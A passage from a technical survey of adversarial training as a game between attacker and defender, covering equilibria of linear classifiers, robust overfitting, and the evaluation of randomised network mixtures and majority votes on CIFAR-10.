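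The attack is also a best response to this classifier. It shifts each feature the classifier uses by the maximum amount, and its changes to the other features make no difference. In the two-feature example, it moves the plus examples to (0.2, 0), and the defender replies with the classifier (5, 0). The attacks in the cycle put the second feature at −0.4 or 1.2 instead of 0. Either value separates the two classes, so the defender's reply uses that feature.

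The two normal classes on a line had a similar equilibrium, in which the attacker had to move examples that were already far from the boundary to support the threshold at 0. Here the attacker has to move features that the classifier ignores.

Every equilibrium of the game gives zero weight to the non-robust features, and all equilibria share the same classifier. Suppose $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are two equilibria. In a zero-sum game, swapping their attacks doesn't change the payoff, so $v$ is also a best response to $\delta_u$. The penalty on large weights makes the best response to any given attack unique, so $u=v$. The attack is not unique, because an example far enough from the boundary has zero loss wherever the attacker moves it.

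Balcan and colleagues point out that their game isn't convex-concave, because the attacker maximises a hinge loss that is convex in the attacker's shift. This obstacle disappears if the attacker chooses a distribution, because the payoff is then linear in the attacker's choice and still convex in $w$. For bounded data, the convex minimax theorem of Meunier and colleagues already implies a zero duality gap for deterministic classifiers. The explicit construction adds a formula for the attack and shows which features the defender should ignore.

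### Letting the attack follow the weights

Since the best attack has a formula, the defender can substitute it into the payoff and minimise the result directly:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. It minimises the robust risk plus the penalty, which is a convex function of $w$ with a single minimum, at the equilibrium classifier.

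The formula shows why the defender drops non-robust features. One unit of weight on feature $i$ raises the correct answer's score by at most $|\mu_i|$ on average, while the attack lowers it by $\varepsilon$, which is larger when the feature is non-robust. In alternating training, the attack stays fixed while the weights change, so the defender doesn't account for this reduction until the next round.

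An experiment compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean ±0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The robust feature was right 70% of the time, and the attack budget was 0.02. After alternating training, the classifier was right about all the untouched test examples and none of the attacked ones. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% accuracy on both.

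For a plus example, the weak features add up to 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so their sum almost never has the wrong sign. The attack changes the average to −20. No classifier of any kind can do better than 70% under attack, because the attacker can shift the weak features by 0.01 and make them identically distributed in both classes.

The run used $\lambda=0.01$, which is far too small for the theorem's condition. It illustrates the cycle but doesn't test the theorem.

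A second experiment separated handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, with a budget of 64/255 per pixel and five gradient steps after each attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and about 20% with alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the failure also occurs on data that violate the assumptions.

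With one gradient step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, alternating training lost about ten percentage points of robustness, and with three, almost twenty. Danskin's theorem explains this result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. A defender who takes one step and then recomputes the attack is doing gradient descent on the robust risk, just as optimal adversarial training does.

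Standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, also takes one step per attack. The cycle is a problem for a defender who fits each attacked data set thoroughly before the next attack. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes exact best responses, which training in practice only approximates.

The other assumptions matter to different degrees:

- **Symmetric means** cost little, because we can subtract the midpoint of the two class means from each feature.
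- **Independence** is essential to the claim that the equilibrium classifier ignores non-robust features. Suppose one feature is the label plus random noise and another is the noise itself. The second has mean zero in both classes, so it counts as non-robust, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label. For a small budget, a good robust classifier uses both.
- **Linearity** provides the formula for the attack. It also means that only the averages of a non-robust feature matter. If a feature is always 0 in one class and equally likely to be −10 or 10 in the other, a linear classifier has no use for it, but a non-linear one can separate the classes perfectly, even under attack with a budget of 1.

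### Small steps between a fixed set of classifiers

When the defender needs to randomise, small steps also prevent the cycle. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for a fixed set of $L$ classifiers whose losses lie between 0 and $M$. It looks for the best odds $q$ with which to choose among them, starting from equal odds. Each of its $T$ rounds has three steps:

1. Find a best response to the current odds.
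2. Compute the vector $g$ of the $L$ classifiers' average losses on the attacked data.
3. Replace $q$ by $q-\eta g$, with step size $\eta=2/(M\sqrt{LT})$, and project the result back onto the set of valid odds.

The robust risk $R(q)$ is a convex function of the odds, and $g$ is one of its subgradients, the counterpart of a gradient for functions with kinks. If the attack in step 1 is only approximate, let $\delta$ be the largest error it causes in any classifier's average loss. The distance from the best odds $q^*$ then satisfies

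$$\|q_t-q^*\|^2\le\|q_{t-1}-q^*\|^2-2\eta\big[R(q_{t-1})-R(q^*)\big]+4\eta\delta+\eta^2M^2L$$

A round with a high excess risk therefore brings the odds closer to $q^*$, and this can't go on forever because a distance can't fall below zero. Adding up the inequality over all rounds gives

$$\min_{t\le T}R(q_t)-R(q^*)\;\le\;2\delta+2M\sqrt{\frac LT}$$

With two classifiers, $M=1$ and an exact attack, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 80,000 steps. The guarantee covers only the best round, so the defender has to record the robust risk every round.

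The bound can be very pessimistic. In the three-point game, starting at equal odds is already optimal. If we instead start with a probability of 0.8 on the left classifier and use 0.005, the step size for 80,000 rounds, each round moves 0.00125 of probability to the right classifier. The robust error is within 0.01 of the optimum after 224 rounds. With a step size of 4 or more, a defender who starts with only the left classifier would switch entirely to the right one and then back, which is the cycle of best responses.

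Step 1 requires an oracle, a subroutine that returns an attack within $\delta$ of the best one. More rounds reduce the second term of the bound but not $2\delta$, so if $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound on the gap never falls below 0.1. For neural networks, the $\delta$ of a gradient attack is unknown, so the bound is of little practical use.

Meunier and colleagues tested the algorithm on a noisy version of the three-point game in the plane, with ten random linear classifiers. For each example, they drew 1,000 random locations within the budget and used the worst one. This brute-force search is good enough in two dimensions but would not work for images, which have thousands. For budgets above 2, the best mixture had a strictly lower robust risk than the best single classifier.

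They also propose a smoothed version, which reduces the attacker's payoff when it concentrates on a few locations. This allows faster gradient methods, whose error shrinks like $1/T^2$, but only for the smoothed problem. The algorithm estimates the smoothed loss from random locations, and the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of smoothing. With $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000.

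### Replying to the average of past rounds

Another way to avoid the cycle is to respond to the average of the opponent's past choices. In the three-point game, an attacker who did this would soon be responding to a nearly even mix of two choices. But Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), cited by Balcan and colleagues, showed that the players' choices can cycle even when both use cautious learning rules whose average payoffs approach the value of the game.

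Xie and colleagues use averaging to train both the networks in a mixture and their odds. They note that Meunier and colleagues' heuristic for this case isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In their own method, the attacker responds to the average of all the defender's mixtures so far, with a smoothing term like the one above. The defender adjusts each network's weights to reduce its loss, and raises the odds of networks with lower loss. Xie and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly like $1/T$, where $T$ is now the running time.

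The proof covers an idealised continuous-time version in which the defender starts with a mixture spread over the whole parameter space. It doesn't extend to the algorithm that is actually run, which uses a few networks. To get the $1/T$ rate, the proof also gives the weights a speed proportional to $1/T^2$, so each network moves a distance of order $1/T$ over a run of length $T$. Almost all the progress in the proof therefore comes from changing the odds of choosing each network, and the theorem gives little evidence about whether training the networks themselves leads to an equilibrium.

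### When the trainer becomes too strong

Late in training, adversarially trained networks often keep gaining robust accuracy on the training images while losing it on test images, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating adversarial training as a game between two algorithms, one that updates the network and one that attacks it.

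In this account, the attacker and the network are balanced at first. The attacker adds non-robust features of a wrong class to each image, and the network can't memorise them all. Programmers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, partway through training. Smaller updates let the network draw finer boundaries around individual training images, and it learns to assign the added features to the image's original class. If it memorises a training image of a cat with added dog features, it links some dog features with the label "cat", which gives an attacker an easy way to make it classify a test image of a dog as a cat.

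Several experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Robust overfitting began immediately after a cut in the learning rate, whenever the cut came, and didn't occur without one. Wang and colleagues also saved attacked images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. Without a cut, the network later classified fewer than 25% of them correctly, but after a cut it got most of them right. As the account predicts, the more often the network mistook class A for class B in training before the cut, the more often it tended to mistake B for A on test images afterward.

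Overfitting was worst when the training attack had a budget of about 10/255, and milder with weaker or stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues reason that a weak attack adds few non-robust features to memorise, while a strong one adds more than the network can fit.

Their remedy, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate less and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past weights. They tested it with AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, at a budget of 8/255. With ordinary adversarial training, a small network's robust accuracy fell from 47.5% at the best checkpoint to 42.3% at the end of training. With ReBAT, it was 51.1% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the end.

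The experiments are good evidence of memorisation, but the "balance" is a plateau in training, not a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium of the game on the training images may even be the wrong target. An attack of 8/255 per pixel moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance, and Dai and colleagues calculate that the lowest possible robust error on the training set is zero even for attacks that move an image by up to 2. Cutting the learning rate may therefore bring the network closer to the equilibrium on the training images while making it less robust on new ones.

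## Mixtures of neural networks on CIFAR-10: how much the theory buys in practice

Networks of one fixed architecture are a limited family, so a mixture of them may beat any single network in the family. Three teams tried to get this benefit by training small mixtures on CIFAR-10, and they attacked the test images with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Their figures date from 2020 to 2023, so they are useful for comparing methods but don't show how robust the best networks are today.

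### Two networks with odds of four to one

Pinot and colleagues build a mixture of two networks by a method they call boosted adversarial training. They train the first network by ordinary adversarial training with a 20-step attack. They then train the second network only on adversarial versions of the training images made by attacking the first. For each image, the mixture uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

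They tested the mixture with a 100-step gradient attack and with a second attack that looks for the smallest successful change in Euclidean distance. Both attacks know the odds, so they can average over the two networks exactly instead of estimating the average from repeated draws. The table gives the share of test images each classifier got right:

| Classifier | Untouched images | Attack of up to 8/255 per pixel | Attack of up to 0.8 in Euclidean distance |
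|---|---|---|---|
| one network, ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| one network, adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| mixture of two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The 0.55 can't be the mixture's true accuracy under attack if its first network is no more robust than the single adversarially trained one. An attacker who ignores the second network can fool the first on 58% of the images. On those images the mixture is right only if it happens to draw the second network, so at most 20% of the time. Even if it were right about every other image, its accuracy would be at most

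$$0.42+0.2\times0.58=0.536$$

The same calculation for the Euclidean attack gives a ceiling of 0.48, below the reported 0.53. The real ceilings are probably lower, because a network that wasn't trained on attacks against itself tends to be easy to fool. If the attacker can fool the second network on every image, the mixture's accuracy under the first attack is at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.452, barely better than the single network's.

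Pinot and colleagues say their theorem on mixtures ensures that the mixture does at least as well as its first network. But the theorem assumes an attacker who is penalized for each example moved, and for a mixing probability of 0.8 the penalty must be between 0.2 and 0.8. The gradient attack in the experiment has no such penalty. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not certify any level of accuracy and that better attacks tend to appear.

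### Attacking the average and attacking the expected error

Suppose a mixture uses network $f_k$ with probability $p_k$. The attacker wants to maximise the expected error, which is the total probability of the networks that are wrong at the attacked input. This quantity jumps as networks fail and is flat in between, so a gradient attack needs a substitute. There are two common ones:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\ell\big(f_k(x'),y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell\Big(\sum_k p_k f_k(x'),\,y\Big)$$

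The left expression is the average surrogate loss, which later papers use. Pinot and colleagues recommend the one on the right, which averages the networks' scores before computing the loss. Either can mislead the attacker.

For example, suppose an input sits at the origin of the plane and the attacker can move it by up to 1. The mixture uses one of two linear classifiers, chosen with equal probability, which give the correct label the scores $0.9-x_1$ and $0.9-x_2$. The attacker can fool either classifier by moving the input straight across that classifier's boundary, but can't fool both at once because the nearest point where both fail is 1.27 away.

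| Move | Average score of the correct label | Average cross-entropy | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight at one boundary, to (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1/2 |
| diagonally, to (0.71, 0.71) | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0 |

The diagonal move scores better as an attack under both substitutes, although it fools neither classifier. A gradient attack that starts at the origin moves along the diagonal and fails, which makes the example look safe.

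In the three-point game, the gradients of the left and right classifiers cancel, so their average score is the same everywhere. An attack on the average prediction therefore has no gradient to follow and never moves the minus point at 0, even though moving it to either end works half the time. An attack on the average loss also stalls if it starts exactly at 0, but from a random start it moves to one of the ends.

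Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that this weakness is general. Against a mixture of linear classifiers, each step of an attack on the average loss is also a step against a single linear classifier whose weights combine those of the members, and which need not be in the mixture. The attack can therefore fail even when every member classifies the original example correctly and a successful attack exists. They add that training networks to have dissimilar gradients, a popular way to diversify an ensemble, can make a mixture look more robust than it is because of this flaw.

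Their own attack, ARC, targets the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each linear classifier, it finds the direction of the shortest move that would fool the classifier, then shifts the current perturbation far enough in that direction to fool it, if the budget allows. It keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. In the example above, the first step already gives an expected error of 1/2.

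Boosted adversarial training was tested on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures. Under the gradient attack on the average loss, the mixtures appeared about 15 percentage points more robust than single adversarially trained networks. Under the ARC attack, the mixtures were less robust than the single networks for all five architectures.

Finding the best attack on a mixture is hard even when each member is easy to attack. The best attack on one linear classifier has a formula, but Meunier and colleagues show that finding the best attack on an equally weighted mixture of many is equivalent to finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes on a data set, which is NP-hard. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) gives a similar result when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, and had earlier noted that attacks on the average of several classifiers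 can be arbitrarily ineffective. Mixing can therefore raise the measured accuracy because good attacks are harder to find, even if they are just as common.

Any attack gives only a lower bound on the robust error, and so an upper bound on the robust accuracy. If the attack is further from optimal against the mixture than against the single network, the comparison is biased towards the mixture. Certificates don't easily settle whether mixing helps. If we prove, for each network separately, which images no attack within the budget can make it misclassify, then the mixture's robust accuracy is at least the average of its members' certified accuracies, but that average is never higher than the best member's. To certify that mixing helps, we would also have to prove that, for some images, the attacker can fool each of two networks separately but not both with the same perturbation.

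### Smoothing the attacker

Meunier and colleagues train all the networks in a mixture together and adjust the odds as they go. Their method for the odds starts from the smoothed version of the attacker's problem mentioned earlier, called an entropic relaxation. Let $g$ be the mixture's average loss, and let $U_i$ be a fixed reference distribution over the inputs within the budget of example $i$, such as the uniform one. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q_i$ over the same inputs and pays for departing from $U_i$:

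$$\sup_{Q_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[g]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,U_i)\Big\}=\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim U_i}\big[e^{g(x',y_i)/\alpha}\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as $Q_i$ concentrates on inputs that are rare under $U_i$. The best $Q_i$ weights each input in proportion to $e^{g/\alpha}$, so it favours inputs with high loss without putting all its weight on the input with the highest loss. Computing the right-hand side requires only an average over random inputs, not a search for the worst one.

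For the minus at 0 in the three-point game, an even mixture has a loss of 1/2 on half of the interval from −1 to 1 and 0 on the rest. The smoothed loss is 0.28 for $\alpha=1$, 0.43 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.49 for $\alpha=0.01$. It falls towards the average loss, 0.25, as $\alpha$ grows, and rises to the worst loss, 0.5, as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

How small $\alpha$ must be depends on how rare good attacks are. If at least a share $C$ of $U_i$ has a loss within $\beta$ of the worst, for every example and every mixture, the smoothing changes the optimal value by at most

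$$2\alpha\ln\frac1C+\beta$$

In the three-point case $C$ is 1/2, so the bound is small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a good attack had to put each of them in the right half of its range, $C$ would be $2^{-3072}$, and even with $\alpha=0.001$ the bound would be about 4.3, while the loss never exceeds 1. Random inputs would also almost never include a good attack.

On images, Meunier and colleagues therefore replace the random inputs with the results of five three-step gradient attacks and set $\alpha$ to 0.001. With these settings, the smoothed value is within 0.002 of the largest loss, so hardly any smoothing remains. They report that the procedure made training more stable and the mixtures more robust. The repeated attacks may have contributed more to these improvements than the entropy term.

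### Training several networks at once

The algorithm for images is a heuristic, without the convergence guarantee that Meunier and colleagues prove for a fixed set of classifiers. In each round, it attacks a batch of images using the average loss of the current mixture, picks one network at random and takes one gradient step on that network's weights. Occasionally, it holds the weights fixed and updates the mixture's probabilities. With a single network, this is ordinary adversarial training.

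The experiments used mixtures of up to four ResNet18s (a standard 18-layer network), with 200 epochs of training per network. Every attack has to go through all the networks, so training time grows faster than the number of networks. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, two networks took about four times as long, three took eight times and four took twelve.

Meunier and colleagues ran the final test with AutoPGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, using 100 steps and five restarts. The mixtures were a little over one percentage point more robust than the single network and no less accurate on untouched images. This is a small gain for the extra computation. They kept the better of two runs for each set-up, and with 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone. They say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

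They also chose when to stop training by attacking the test images with a weaker, 20-step attack. With five networks, the mixture looked most robust at epoch 198 under this attack, but under the stronger attack its accuracy was 45.3% at epoch 198 and 47.6% at epoch 101. Relying on a weak attack can therefore lead the defender to keep a less robust version of the mixture.

### Moving the networks and the odds together

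Xie and colleagues update both the networks' weights and each network's probability in every round. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a factor that decreases exponentially with that network's loss, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The attacker samples from the smoothed best response by running a gradient attack with random noise added at each step.

The convergence proof depends on an attacker who responds to the average of all past mixtures, but in the image experiments the attacker responds only to the most recent one. The tested method therefore resembles that of Meunier and colleagues, with different updates and a noisier attack. It needs less computation, though. For mixtures of two, three and four networks, each round takes about two, three and four times the computation of a single network.

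They retrained the earlier methods and tested all of them with two versions of AutoPGD. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss based on differences between the scores. The last column counts an image as correct only to the extent that the classifier withstands both, in per cent:

| Method | Networks | Untouched images | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack | Both attacks |
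|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Meunier and colleagues | 2 | 79.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | 81.1 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4 | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

The method of Pinot and colleagues has the best result under the cross-entropy attack and the worst under the other attack. Its second network was trained on images attacked using cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy test mostly repeats its training. When both attacks are used, the method does worse than a single network, as Dbouk and Shanbhag also found.

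The gain that Meunier and colleagues reported disappears on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, their mixtures keep an advantage of 0.5 to 1 point. The mixtures of Xie and colleagues gain 0.9 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.3 on CIFAR-100, but those figures come from their own tests. Both versions of AutoPGD average over the networks, so they may share the weakness that ARC exposed. Changing the training schedule can raise accuracy more than adding three networks. ReBAT, the remedy for robust overfitting described earlier, added 3.6 points to a single small network's accuracy, though under a different set of attacks.

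The formula with the matching penny gap suggests why mixing gains so little. If each of the four networks were as robust as the single one, the average gap would be only 1.8 points. If instead the attacker could fool any one of four equally likely networks on the other 52.4% of the images, but never two at once, the gap would be 39 points. So on most images where the attacker can fool any network, the same change apparently fools nearly all of them. This is only an estimate, because the accuracies of the networks in the mixture may differ from the single network's.

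Part of the gain may also be unrelated to randomising. In a two-dimensional test by Xie and colleagues, with linear classifiers and the logistic loss, a mixture of 20 had a lower robust training loss than a single classifier. That loss is convex in the weights, so, as we saw earlier, some single classifier does at least as well as the mixture. The one they compared with must therefore not have been the best one.

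A similar result holds for networks because cross-entropy is convex in the scores. Averaging the four networks' scores gives a robust cross-entropy no higher than choosing a network at random. Choosing at random can still lead to fewer mistakes, and it takes less compute because only one network runs on each image.

None of these experiments shows how close the mixtures came to an equilibrium. To measure that, we would need the mixture's true robust loss and the lowest loss any mixture could reach against a fixed attack. A gradient attack underestimates the robust loss, and training a new network on the attacked images overestimates the lowest loss, so both errors make the mixture look closer to equilibrium than it is.

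*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) takes a more cautious approach than the first experiments. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a randomised ensemble to be useful, gives an efficient way to find the best probabilities for selecting each classifier, and proposes a new boosting algorithm for training such ensembles. It also says that strong and practical randomised defences remain elusive.

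### Replacing the coin with a vote

A classifier that may give different answers to the same input is awkward when the decision matters. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) remove the randomness by making $t$ random draws in advance, reusing them for every input, and answering with the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

Let $e(x,y)$ be the highest probability of a mistake that an attacker can cause on an example, and let $|\mathcal A|$ be the number of different attacks available on it. For any margin $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2 and any $\delta>0$, they prove that if

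$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws, the vote's robust error is at most

$$\delta+\Pr\big[e(x,y)\ge\tfrac12-\eta\big]$$

If the randomised classifier is right clearly more than half the time under every attack, a large enough vote is right every time. But an example counts as lost if the attacker can make the randomised classifier wrong about half the time, and those are the examples for which the equilibrium mixtures had to randomise. In the three-point game, a vote over an odd number of draws always agrees with the classifier drawn more often, and its robust error is 1, against 3/4 for the mixture. In the triangle with three classes, any vote is a deterministic classifier, so its robust error is at least 2/3, against 1/2 for the mixture.

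The theorem also requires a very large number of votes, $t$. Pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, $t$ is about 87 million.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea with 11 votes, and not on a game-theoretic mixture. They started from an earlier defence that fills three quarters of a ResNet18's first layer with random filters and draws new ones for each image. In their version, each of the 11 networks has its own fixed random filters and trains with them, which goes beyond the theorem. They compared its vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence:

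| Classifier | Untouched images | 20-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| vote of 11 networks with fixed filters | 86.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| vote over 30 fresh draws | 85.8% | 62.5% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters do slightly better in every column, so removing the randomness did not hurt performance in these tests. But AutoAttack, which is supposed to be stronger than the plain gradient attack, caused fewer mistakes here. It evidently missed some perturbations that cause mistakes, and the gradient attack may have missed others. The 63.0% is therefore only an upper bound on how often the fixed vote withstands the best possible attack.
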